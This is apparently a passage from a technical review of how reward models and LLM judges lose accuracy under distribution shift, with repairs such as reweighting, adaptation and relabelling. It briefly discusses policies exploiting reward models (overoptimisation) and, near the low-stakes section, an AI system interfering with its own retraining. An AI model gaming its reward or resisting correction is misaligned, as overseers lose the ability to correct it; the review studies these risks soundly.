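| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 67.8% (Anthropic Helpful), 71.3% (UltraFeedback) |
| UltraFeedback | 77.3% | 71.5% (Anthropic Helpful), 73.5% (HelpSteer3) |
| Anthropic Harmless | 72.5% | 64.9% (PKU-SafeRLHF), 70.2% (RAIL) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 89.3% | 92.6% (Anthropic Harmless), 96.5% (RAIL) |
| RAIL | 91.1% | 81.2% (PKU-SafeRLHF), 90.2% (Anthropic Harmless) |

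Across all the reward models, including a second set from the Qwen family, the average loss was 8.4 points between helpfulness datasets and 2.0 between harmlessness datasets. The largest loss was 13.9 points, for a Qwen model that learned from Anthropic Helpful and judged HelpSteer3. Jeon and colleagues' students, by contrast, lost almost nothing in the switch from helpfulness to harmlessness, so a shared name is evidently little guarantee that a model trained on one dataset will judge another well.

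The losses also depend on which dataset is used for training and which for testing. Reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF lost about 10 points on RAIL, but those trained on RAIL did better on PKU-SafeRLHF than models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself. PKU-SafeRLHF seems to contain easy comparisons from which models learn little that applies to other data.

These datasets differ in several ways, so one can't attribute the losses to prompts or responses alone. The average preferred response has 389 tokens (words or parts of words) in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. Human annotators labelled those two datasets, while GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback. Some of the loss may therefore come from concept shift, where different labellers prefer different responses.

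### Connectivity between training and test comparisons

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) offers a theory of what makes one set of comparisons useful for judging another. It starts with what a reward model learns when no scores can reproduce people's preferences exactly, as would happen if people preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Training then finds the scores whose predictions come closest overall, weighting each pair of responses by how often it appears in the data. As with a straight line fitted to a curve, the result is a compromise, and it suits the common comparisons.

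Even if suitable scores exist, the training comparisons may not determine them. Suppose people compare response A with B, and C with D, but never compare a response from one pair with a response from the other. Adding 10 to the scores of both C and D leaves every prediction about the training comparisons unchanged but can reverse the ranking of A and C. More comparisons within the same two pairs won't show which ranking is right.

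**Connectivity** measures how well the training comparisons rule out such alternatives. Take any two reward models f and g of the kind being trained, and let h = f − g be their disagreement about the score of a response. Connectivity is the smallest possible value of

(average of (h(y) − h(y′))² over the training comparisons) / (variance of h over the test responses to a prompt)

The numerator measures how much of the disagreement shows up in training, and the denominator measures how much it matters in the test. Connectivity is zero in the example. If all four responses are equally common in the test and reward models can give them any scores, connectivity rises to 0.78 when B is also compared with C as often as the other pairs are compared, and to 2.67 when all six pairs are compared equally often.

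Accuracy also depends on the margin, which is the true difference in score between two responses. A reward model can misjudge a wide margin somewhat and still get the order right. For any threshold k, the theory guarantees an accuracy of at least

(share of test pairs with a margin of at least k) − C / (k² × connectivity)

where C shrinks as the number of training comparisons grows. Halving connectivity doubles the second term.

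In a test on real data, Pukdee and colleagues trained four linear scoring layers on frozen features from a Llama model, each with 10,000 comparisons from a different dataset. They tested all four on UltraFeedback's general instructions. Another reward model supplied the test labels.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
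| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which emphasise safety, have wide margins but transferred worst, possibly because of their low connectivity. Comparisons between harmful and harmless responses give little information about which of two harmless explanations is clearer, so many different ways of scoring explanations fit the comparisons equally well. SHP, which is closer to the test data by this measure, gave better accuracy despite its narrower margins.

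The explanation is plausible but rests on four datasets, and ranking them by connectivity doesn't perfectly match ranking them by accuracy. PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity, yet its accuracy was no lower. This is compatible with the theory, because connectivity describes the worst pair of reward models and the true scores may be easier to learn. In simulations, low connectivity reliably predicted poor accuracy, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. Because the datasets were the same size, the table doesn't show whether a much larger safety dataset would have closed the gap.

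The way developers collect comparisons also affects connectivity. A common method is to generate N responses, find the best one and pair it with one of the others. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* that a larger N widens the margins but lowers connectivity, because the chosen responses come from the top of the range. The share of comparisons between two responses of below-median quality falls from a quarter when N = 2 to 1 in 65,536 when N = 16. They recommend a large N when preference labels are scarce and a smaller one when labels are plentiful.

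### Judges that meet newer models' answers

Many developers now use a language model as a judge. It reads a question and two responses, often writes out its reasoning, and picks the better response. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied how well judges trained on older models' answers evaluate answers from newer models.

The researchers used olympiad-style mathematics problems with known answers. The older, weaker models solved 17% to 26% of the problems per attempt, and the newer, stronger ones solved 42% to 50%. Each comparison contained a right and a wrong answer from the same model. They trained three language models as judges, using three training methods for each, and counted a judgement as correct only if the judge picked the right answer in both orders.

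All nine judges trained on older models' answers were less accurate on newer models' answers. The newer answers may have been unfamiliar, or they may have been harder to judge because stronger models make subtler mistakes. Keeping the test the same and changing only the training data separates these explanations. Judges trained on the newer answers did better on them in every case, by up to 7.6 percentage points, so at least that much of the best judge's potential accuracy depended on familiarity with such answers.

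The largest judge, with 24 billion parameters, gained the most. An 8-billion-parameter judge trained by the same method gained 4.3 points. Greater capacity therefore didn't keep judges from going out of date. Judges trained on newer answers, however, evaluated older answers nearly as well as judges trained on the older ones, and sometimes better.

Nearly all the judges also did worse on new questions than on new answers to questions they had seen in training, even though both sets of questions came from the same source. The largest judge's performance again dropped the most.

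Research on easy-to-hard generalisation, the transfer of training on easy tasks to harder ones, gives more hopeful results for new questions. This transfer matters for oversight because people may be able to supervise only the easy tasks reliably. Sun and colleagues (2024) found that reward models trained on easy mathematics problems could usefully score answers to harder ones. The two findings are compatible, since a judge can lose accuracy on unfamiliar problems and still rank answers well enough to improve a policy. Perhaps hard solutions also consist largely of steps that occur in easy ones. If so, the transfer may not extend to tasks where difficulty introduces new kinds of error.

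### Which shifts cost the most accuracy?

Reward models do worst when a change in the prompt changes which of the same responses is right. *RMGAP* (2026) tests this with 1,097 cases, each with four responses in different styles and a prompt written so that only one is suitable. The best of 24 reward models picked the suitable response 49.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A reward model that makes little use of the prompt can still work when prompts are translated, but it fails here because the right response depends on the prompt alone.

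Reward models performed up to about 14 points worse when moved to another preference dataset. The judges that Singh and colleagues tested lost between very little and 7.6 points on newer models' answers when trained on older models' answers. Translating the responses lowered performance by 6.6 points, while translating the prompts lowered it by only 2. The difference between responses and prompts is the most reliable of these findings, because LeVine and colleagues measured both with the same reward model and the same comparisons. The other figures come from different models and tasks. These effects were all measured on fixed sets of responses, so the figures understate the harm once a policy starts to search for responses that the reward model overrates.

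## Can a reward model stay accurate while the policy changes?

A reward model goes out of date because the policy moves, so developers can either restrain the policy or keep updating the reward model. The repairs differ in what they need besides the old comparisons:

| Repair | What it needs | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | A copy of the original policy | How far the policy moves |
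| Reweighting | The probabilities that the original and current policies give to the old responses | How much each old comparison counts |
| Adaptation | Unlabelled responses from the current policy | How the reward model represents responses |
| New comparisons | Judgements of the current policy's responses | What the reward model can learn from |

### Limiting the shift with a KL penalty

Most RLHF runs already include the cheapest repair. Instead of the reward model's score alone, the policy maximises

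average score − β × KL(policy ‖ original policy)

The KL divergence here is the average, over responses the policy now writes, of the logarithm of (new probability / old probability). That ratio is the response's importance weight, so the penalty directly penalizes the shift. At a divergence of 10, a typical response is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely under the current policy as under the original.

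The policy that maximises this objective gives each response a probability proportional to

original probability × e^(score / β)

Suppose that one response in 10,000 to some prompt is bad, and that the reward model scores it one point above all the others, which tie. With β = 0.5, the best policy under this objective produces the bad response 0.07% of the time. With β = 0.1, it does so 69% of the time. A strong penalty limits the effect of the reward model's error without correcting it, and would equally limit how often the policy produces an excellent response with the same score and rarity.

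Tuning β therefore helps only to a limited extent. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama tried several values of β with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A weaker penalty than the default improved the policy's summaries, but no value they tried did as well as their own method, which updates the reward model.

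### Why more of the old comparisons don't help

Call the original policy π₁ and the current one πᵢ. As the number of comparisons between π₁'s responses grows, the reward model's parameters approach θ°, the values with the lowest average loss on such comparisons. The policy now needs θ*, the values with the lowest average loss on comparisons between πᵢ's responses. By the definition of θ*,

loss of θ° on πᵢ's responses ≥ loss of θ* on πᵢ's responses

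If the two losses differ, unlimited data from π₁ won't remove the difference, and the estimate will converge to the wrong value. Statisticians call such an estimate inconsistent. The policy's updates then rely on the wrong reward model, so even unlimited training may not produce the best policy.

Shimodaira's result implies that there is no gap if the reward model can represent people's preferences exactly, so the inequality alone doesn't prove that there is one. Ackermann and colleagues assume that the model can't do this, and describe overoptimisation as covariate shift under misspecification. Thin coverage may be a bigger problem for a large reward model, and reweighting does little about it.

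### Reweighting the old comparisons

The chance of drawing a particular comparison, in which people prefer response a to response b for a prompt s, is

P(s) × π(a|s) × π(b|s) × P(people prefer a to b)

Only the middle two factors depend on the policy. Dividing the chance under πᵢ by the chance under π₁ cancels the others and leaves the importance weight

w = πᵢ(a|s) πᵢ(b|s) / (π₁(a|s) π₁(b|s))

Most users of importance weights have to estimate them, but a developer can calculate the exact probability a language model gives any response. That probability is never zero, so the weight always exists. However, the developer needs to know which policy wrote the old responses, which rules out many public preference datasets.

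With these weights, the reward model's loss approaches the best achievable on the current policy's responses as data accumulate. Ackermann and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its excess loss is at most

4W × ℜ + W × B × √((2/N) ln(2/δ))

Here N is the number of comparisons, W is the largest weight, and B is the largest possible loss on one comparison. The Rademacher complexity ℜ measures how well reward models of this kind can fit random labels. For suitable models, it shrinks as N grows.

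Both terms are proportional to W, so if W is ten times larger, keeping the square-root term the same takes a hundred times as many comparisons. The experiments used about 278,000 comparisons. If B is 1 and δ is 5%, the square-root term alone exceeds 1 once W passes about 200, and the bound then guarantees nothing.

Weights can easily get that large because each one is a product over tokens. If both responses have 50 tokens and the current policy makes each token 10% more likely, the weight is about 13,800.

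### What the method gained

After every 100,000 training samples, the researchers recalculated the weights, retrained the reward model on the same comparisons and continued training the policy. Each round, they also reset PPO's value function, which predicts expected reward, and measured the KL penalty from the policy at the start of that round instead of from the original policy.

An 8-billion-parameter reward model labelled the comparisons and judged the results in place of people. The table shows how often it preferred the trained policy's response to a reference response. The rounds include the initial one, which used the unweighted reward model.

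| Task and policy | Standard training | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The standard method was PPO, except for the largest model, which used the related algorithm GRPO. Only the first row is an average of three runs, with standard deviations of 2.7 points for PPO and 1.7 for three rounds. The largest gain, for Pythia 2.8B, is partly due to a poor baseline, because PPO did worse there than direct preference optimisation (64.8%). When GPT-4.1 nano was the labeller and judge, the smallest Pythia model still improved from 57.0% to 70.4%. Three rounds took 19% longer than ordinary PPO and required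 no new labels.

### How much of the gain comes from the weights?

In the experiments, the method used hardly any weighting. To reduce variance, the researchers converted the weights to relative weights, which can't exceed 10 here, and then raised them to the power 0.001, which made them nearly equal. The table shows how this affects the weight of a comparison whose probability has changed by a given factor.

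| Ratio of new to old probability | Exponent of 0.001 alone | Relative weight, then exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 1.259 | 1.002 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.014 | 1.002 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 0.986 | 0.986 |
| 1/10¹⁰⁰ | 0.794 | 0.794 |

A comparison that has become a million times more likely gets 0.2% more weight than before. Comparisons lose noticeable weight only when the current policy would almost never write their responses. Even if half the data were in the top row and half in the bottom row, the top row's share of the total weight would rise only from 50% to 56%.

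Ackermann and colleagues justify the exponent by saying it roughly takes the geometric mean of the per-token ratios. For two responses of 106 tokens each, the length they give, the geometric mean would require an exponent of about 0.005, and theirs is about a fifth of that. The error bound doesn't apply to the method as run either, because weights this close to 1 leave the reward model fitted to nearly the same distribution as before.

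An ablation with one run per version points to another cause:

| Version, Pythia 1B on summaries | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with value function resets | 60.0% |
| PPO with a moving KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference while keeping the first reward model accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained. ProRL, a method for long reinforcement learning runs, resets its reference in the same way.

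The other 4.2 points could come from the weights or from retraining itself. A newly trained reward model may make somewhat different errors, so a policy that has learned to exploit the old one loses part of its advantage. Retraining with equal weights would separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't include that test.

Chance could also explain a difference of this size. PPO scored 59.6% in the ablation but 64.4% in a separate comparison of exponents on the same task. In that comparison, exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, with no trend. The full procedure seems to beat standard training, but these results don't show that importance weighting is the reason.

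The moving reference also has a cost. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, show that if each round reaches its optimum with the same reward model, the policy after m rounds is proportional to

original probability × e^(m × score / β)

Three rounds are then equivalent to one round with a third of the penalty. In the earlier example with β = 0.5, the share of the bad response rises from 0.07% after one round to 3.9% after three and almost 100% after ten. The penalty still slows the policy but no longer limits how far it can move. Part of the gain may come from the weaker penalty, although lowering β in ordinary PPO didn't match the full method.

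The best evidence for the weights themselves comes from a small artificial problem in which a "response" is a point in a plane. The researchers used the full weights and a reward model with four hidden units, which could fit only part of the reward surface at a time. Each reweighted model was accurate near the current policy, and three rounds came close to the best possible reward, while ordinary PPO improved at first and then got worse. Weighting can therefore work when the reward model is too simple to fit the whole surface and the old data still cover the new region, though long texts rarely meet the second condition.

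### Adapting to unlabelled responses

The current policy can produce any number of new responses, and a reward model might learn from them even without labels. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, do this with DIAL, which adds a second output, the critic, to the reward model. The critic learns to tell old responses from new ones using the model's internal representations. The rest of the model learns to make old and new responses hard to tell apart while still ranking the old comparisons correctly. The hope is that the features that separate good responses from bad ones in the old data will then also separate them in the new data.

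The supporting theorem bounds the error on new responses by

error on old responses + (K/2) × W₁

where K limits how quickly the score can change as a response changes. W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance one must move the old responses to turn their distribution into the new one. But the proof tracks only how far the scores can move. It leaves out the possibility that people rank two new responses differently from the similar old ones, which λ covers in Ben-David and colleagues' bound.

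In tests on fixed datasets, DIAL worked best when the change was superficial. A reward model trained on English comparisons averaged 62% accuracy on Korean, Thai and Chinese translations. DIAL raised this to 66%, about the same as training on labels in those languages. When the change was from short fragments of student essays to whole essays, DIAL raised the rank correlation with human scores from 0.51 to 0.56, but a model trained on labelled essays reached 0.86.

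Wu and Choudhury also tried DIAL during reinforcement learning. They used 227 prompts that a 2-billion-parameter model should either answer or refuse, such as a harmless question about how to "kill" a Python process. After each pass through the prompts, they collected one new response to each and adapted the reward model. In three runs, the policy improved faster than with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out prompts. However, the choice between refusing and complying is much simpler than most choices a reward model has to judge.

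Successful training can also cause errors. Suppose half of the old responses are good, but the policy has improved and 80% of its new ones are. If the reward model's representations of old and new responses become indistinguishable, and it judges the old ones correctly, it will rate only half of the new ones as good. At least 30% of its verdicts on them will be wrong. Matching the two distributions also hides any new fault that sets the policy's responses apart. DIAL gives the matching term a small weight, which limits both the problem and the adaptation.

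Wu and Choudhury mention a related shortcut. If the old task is to spot a vegetable among fruit and the new one is to spot a fruit among vegetables, the model can match fruit with vegetables and still learn "not fruit", a rule that gives wrong answers on the new task.

Another approach, RLP-SPG, generates the missing preference labels from the policy's own responses. It samples several responses from the current policy, groups those that mean the same, and treats a response from the largest group as preferred to one from another group, though people may not prefer what the policy writes most often. Ackermann and colleagues had to write their own version, which did worse than PPO in three of the four settings they tested.

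### Preparing for a shift that nobody can predict

Sometimes a developer has no sample of the new cases. In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025) train the reward model to minimise its worst-case loss over all distributions within a distance ρ of the training distribution. They mainly address changes in prompts, and they measure distance by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of cases.

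In each batch, the method moves a share ρ of the weight from the comparisons with the lowest loss to the one with the highest. With ten comparisons and ρ = 0.2, the two easiest drop out and the hardest counts three times as much as usual. On a benchmark whose data differed from the training data, a 2-billion-parameter reward model scored as follows:

| ρ | Average score | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
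| 0 (ordinary training) | 72.3% | 66.8% |
| 0.1 | 72.7% | 68.9% |
| 0.2 | 72.9% | 71.4% |
| 0.4 | 61.0% | 52.1% |
| 1.0 | 46.4% | 44.7% |

The best average is within the margin of error of the average from ordinary training. Reasoning improved by 4.6 points, which Mandal and colleagues say they can't explain, while performance on difficult chat comparisons fell by 2.5. They attribute the collapse at larger ρ to the very wide range of shifts the model must withstand. Wrong or inconsistent labels may also contribute to the collapse, since the hardest comparison in a batch is often mislabelled.

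The values of ρ that worked are small compared with the shifts here. The software company's shift from 5% to 50% security changes has a total variation distance of 0.45. Reinforcement learning can bring the distance close to 1, because most of the policy's new responses may have been extremely unlikely before. Like other reweighting methods, this one also can't cover the new kinds of response that the policy will produce.

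### Collecting new comparisons

The other repairs lack new judgements of the current policy's responses. Developers commonly collect such judgements repeatedly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes production RLHF as a process in which developers keep updating the preference data and reward models. The practice goes back to Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, who found in 2022 that their reward models were unreliable on high-scoring responses, which were rare in the training data. Meta's Llama 3 also went through several rounds of sampling and preference training. In some such pipelines, however, a pretrained reward model labelled the pairs, which passes on that model's errors.

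*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested how well this works. In each of four rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model standing in for people compared responses that the current policy gave to 1,000 instructions. The researchers then trained a much smaller reward model and optimised a 410-million-parameter policy against it.

The reward models became harder to exploit with each round, but the gains shrank after the third round for most versions of the method. Every version still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth. Training on the comparisons from all rounds worked far better than training on only the latest ones or on a sample of constant size. Some of that advantage may come from having more data, since the pooled set was four times as large by the last round. The old comparisons also keep training the reward model on what was wrong with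 earlier responses, which the policy could otherwise start producing again.

Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable choice, though it limited how far the policy could improve. When the researchers instead continued from a later policy, it often failed to recover from early overoptimisation, even with a better reward model.

### Why new responses are more informative

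Kim and colleagues offer a theory of why new comparisons help so much. They study direct preference optimisation in a setting where a policy's preferences depend linearly on features of the response. Coverage, C, is the smallest number such that, in every direction of feature space, the ideal policy's responses vary at most C times as much as the sampled ones. If C is large, the sampled responses vary much less than the ideal policy's in at least one direction, so comparing them gives little information about preferences in that direction.

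A learner that sees only the original policy's responses needs at least about C/ε² comparisons in the worst case to get within a distance ε of the ideal parameters. A learner that collects new responses every round needs about the larger of

R²/ε² and C × ln(R/ε)

where R limits how far the ideal parameters can be from the original ones. With R = 10, C = 22,000 and ε = 0.1, that is about 100,000 comparisons instead of 2.2 million, ignoring constants and some smaller factors. Both learners pay for poor coverage at the start. But after a large enough first batch, the updated policy writes responses closer to the ideal ones, so the next batch is more informative and the policy improves again.

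The theory assumes that the model can represent the ideal policy, so this advantage does not come from misspecification, and reweighting the old comparisons would not reproduce it. Kim and colleagues also find that batches should be largest at the beginning, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when precision matters.

The theory also assumes that the labels reflect people's true preferences. If they don't, the policy converges to whatever the labeller prefers. Collecting new comparisons keeps a reward model up to date with its overseer's judgments, but the overseer may be judging responses unlike any it was trained on. New labels from an expert can make up for an outdated reward model, but new labels from a weak overseer may only add errors.

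### When relabelling is enough, and when it isn't

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that continual relabelling would solve the problem of changing distributions if no single error did much harm. He calls a situation low-stakes if only the average quality of many decisions matters, over a period much longer than it takes to collect data and retrain. When the cases change, the system may do badly until developers label the new cases and retrain, but its errors in the meantime do little total harm. Developers don't need to foresee difficult cases, because they can train on them as they arise.

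More formally, let ρ now be the most that one decision can cost, k the number of decisions made before retraining takes effect, and T the total number of decisions. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with a well-aligned system, to the order of

ρ × k × √T

so that the average loss per decision is about ρk/√T. If k is 1,000, that is a tenth of ρ after 100 million decisions and a hundredth after 10 billion. Mathematicians have proved guarantees of this form for simple (convex) learning problems. Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks, but there is no general proof.

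The argument doesn't address whether the labels are right. One objection is that the overseer who labels new cases has to make the large leap to them instead of the model. Christiano doesn't claim that low stakes make AI safe. If people can't understand what an AI system is doing, things can go wrong through thousands of small steps that each look acceptable.

He also presents low stakes as a simplification, since some errors are too damaging to learn from. Suppose the software company trains a coding model and relabels its output every week. A clumsy function wastes a few minutes, and next week's reward model can penalise it, but a leaked signing key can compromise every customer before the company can retrain either model. If one change in 100,000 leaks a key, a weekly set of 1,000 comparisons, with two changes in each, has a 2% chance of including such a change. The company will probably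 learn about the problem from an actual leak, and a human reviewer may miss such a rare fault even when it appears in the sample.

The hardest case is an error that disables the correction process, such as when an AI system interferes with its own retraining. More frequent relabelling shortens the time in which this can happen, but limiting that time doesn't help if a single decision can be catastrophic. Learning during deployment can also be more dangerous than ordinary training, because the errors happen in the real world instead of in a sandbox.

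Christiano treats such errors as a separate problem in *Learning with catastrophes* (2019). In a comment on that essay, Rohin Shah doubted that training must explicitly aim to avoid them. He suggested that even an AI system of low capability would know enough to avoid catastrophes if it were corrigible, meaning that it helps people correct it. The difficulty is then making the system corrigible, and a reward model that misjudges unfamiliar behaviour is poorly suited to that.

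## Can the damage be detected without true labels from the pool?

True labels are expensive, so a developer would like to know whether a change of mix has done any harm before paying for them. The developer may want to know whether the pool differs from the overseer's training mix, whether the overseer's labels are worse on the pool, or whether a student trained on those labels will be worse. The developer can answer the first question from unlabelled cases alone, but answering the other two also requires assumptions that those cases can't confirm.

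### Changes in the inputs

The software company can detect the shift in its inputs by counting security changes, which made up 5% of the grader's training cases but make up half of the backlog. If nobody has defined such groups, a developer can train a classifier to tell training cases from pool cases, as is done to estimate importance weights. If the classifier does better than chance on held-out cases, the mix has changed.

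The classifier's success is weak evidence of harm, though. A new code formatter, for example, would help the classifier separate the two sets but wouldn't affect a grader that ignores formatting. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) gives an example of the reverse, in which the inputs keep the same distribution but random errors corrupt the labels, so no test of the inputs could show that the old model has become less reliable.

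### One pool, two possible accuracies

The simplest estimate of label accuracy reweights old test results. For the company's backlog, this gives 77.5%. But if an unfamiliar encryption library has lowered the grader's accuracy on security changes from 60% to 40%, the true figure is 67.5%.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that every estimate of accuracy made without true labels from the pool depends on an assumption. Even someone who knew the training distribution and the distribution of the pool's inputs exactly could not work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the pool without an assumption that determined the right answers there. Covariate shift and label shift are two such assumptions, and they can give different accuracies for the same data.

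Suppose an overseer flags a change as unsafe whenever a warning light is on, and the light comes on for 95% of unsafe changes and 30% of safe ones. Half of the training changes were unsafe, so the light was on for 62.5% of all training changes and the overseer was right 82.5% of the time. In the pool, the light is on for only 36.5% of changes.

| | Covariate shift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|
| What stays the same | The chance that a change is unsafe, given the light | The chance that the light is on, given a safe or an unsafe change |
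| Unsafe share of the pool | 32% | 10% |
| Overseer's accuracy on the pool | 87% | 72.5% |

The overseer has become either 4.5 points more accurate or 10 points less accurate. Collecting more unlabelled changes would measure the 36.5% more precisely but would not show which of the two happened. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for methods that output a set of plausible answers instead of one. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), research on label-free estimates has mostly relied on strong assumptions about where a shift comes from, but in practice the population and the quality of the data can change together.

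### Confidence

Garg and colleagues also propose a practical estimate based on the model's confidence, called average thresholded confidence:

1. On held-out cases from the training mix, find the confidence threshold below which the share of cases equals the model's error rate.
2. Use the share of the pool that falls below the same threshold as the estimated error rate there.

The company's grader had an error rate of 6.75% on its training mix. If its confidence tracked its errors, so that 5% of routine changes and 40% of security changes fell below the threshold, then 22.5% of the backlog would fall below it and the method would correctly estimate the grader's accuracy there at 77.5%. If the grader were equally confident about both kinds of change, the estimate would stay at 93.25%, the accuracy on the training mix, while the true accuracy on the backlog was 77.5%.

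In tests on image and language data, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods. But the method works only if confidence falls along with accuracy, and LeVine and colleagues found that this doesn't always happen when reward models score slightly garbled responses.

Selecting individual labels by the weak model's confidence can also help on one task and hurt on another. In one experiment by Uzunoğlu and colleagues, a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model labelled mathematics problems for an 8-billion-parameter Llama student. The student scored 45.8% before training, 43.0% after training on randomly selected weak labels, and 41.3% after training on the labels on which Gemma was most confident. On chess puzzles, however, a Qwen student scored 27.0% with randomly selected weak labels and 36.9% with the most confident ones, about the same as with true labels.

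### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detectors are meant to flag individual cases unlike the training data. Most use the model's confidence or the distance between a case's internal features and those of the training cases. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither measures unfamiliarity. A model trained only to tell trucks from cars need not learn what distinguishes a dog from either, so it may confidently classify a dog as a truck.

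In tests on 14 image models, confidence-based detectors set to accept 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones. For a language model trained to judge how two sentences are related, the detectors accepted over 90% of cases from two other datasets. The detectors also raised false alarms about familiar images that showed several objects, because the model's confidence was split among the objects. Larger models did somewhat better, but the problem remained even in the largest.

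An overseer can label an unfamiliar case correctly, so these rates don't measure missed damage. One of the two language datasets used the same three answers as the training data, so the model may have labelled much of it correctly. Still, a lack of warnings is weak evidence that a pool is familiar.

For reward models, LeVine and colleagues tried the measure −ln(e^r₁ + e^r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two responses. With a threshold that accepted 95% of the English comparisons, it also accepted 71% of those with translated responses. This may be because training on comparisons determines only the difference between the two responses' scores, while the measure also depends on their overall level.

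### Disagreement

Disagreement between overseers is another warning that requires no true labels, although it can't reveal an error they all share. To find out how common such errors are, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer of 100 people served as the truth. If the average correlation between the errors of k judges is φ, their votes are worth about

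k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2.

The judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items, and 29 of those unanimous answers were wrong. On the other 681 items, the majority was wrong about 250 times. Disagreement therefore marked roughly 90% of the panel's errors, but only by marking two thirds of all the items. Unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. (Kohli chose the items to include many on which people disagree, so the rates would differ on more clear-cut tasks.)

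Asking one model repeatedly adds even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated votes from Qwen3 judges. By Kohli's formula, nine such votes are equivalent to fewer than 1.1 independent votes.

Inconsistent verdicts can also reveal a judge's errors without true labels. When the researchers swapped the order of the two responses, MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges, changed 14.7% of its verdicts. If one response in each pair is better, one of the two contradictory verdicts must be wrong, so the judge's average error rate over both orders is at least 7.35%. Across eight judges, those that changed more verdicts tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.96, though on only one dataset. Swapping the order doesn't reveal an error when the judge picks the same wrong response both times.

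### Trust functions have a training mix of their own

Uzunoğlu and colleagues filter weak labels using trust functions, which check for signs of error in the overseer's last-layer activations at the final token of its answer.

Other work supports the idea that activations contain such information. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used activations recorded before a model began writing a program to predict whether the program would pass its tests. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), which measures how well the predictions separate passing programs from failing ones, was 0.88. Guessing would give 0.5, and predicting from prompt length gave 0.66. The evaluation problems were new but came from the same benchmark as the training problems, so this doesn't show that the predictions would still work if the mix of cases changed.

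Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested such changes by training trust functions on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, and applying them to five other question sets. The table shows the results. The overseers were a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters and an OLMo2 model with 1 billion.

| Pool | AUC, Qwen | AUC, OLMo2 | Kept labels that were right, Qwen | Kept labels that were right, OLMo2 |
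|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 0.997 | 0.998 | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.998 | 0.996 | 99.5% | 98.1% |
| OpenBookQA | 1.000 | 1.000 | 100% | 100% |
| SciQ | 0.851 | 0.781 | 98.0% | 92.0% |
| SocialIQA | 0.761 | 0.689 | 90.5% | 75.5% |

The first three rows look too good for a transfer to new questions, and overlapping data may explain why. MMLU has about 16,000 questions, but the paper reports about 100,000 training questions. That is about the size of an auxiliary training file distributed with MMLU, which includes questions from ARC and OpenBookQA. If the researchers used this file, the trust functions were trained on many of the pool's questions and answers, and the student scores averaged over all five sets are probably too optimistic. SciQ and SocialIQA would then be the better guide to how the filter handles an unfamiliar pool.

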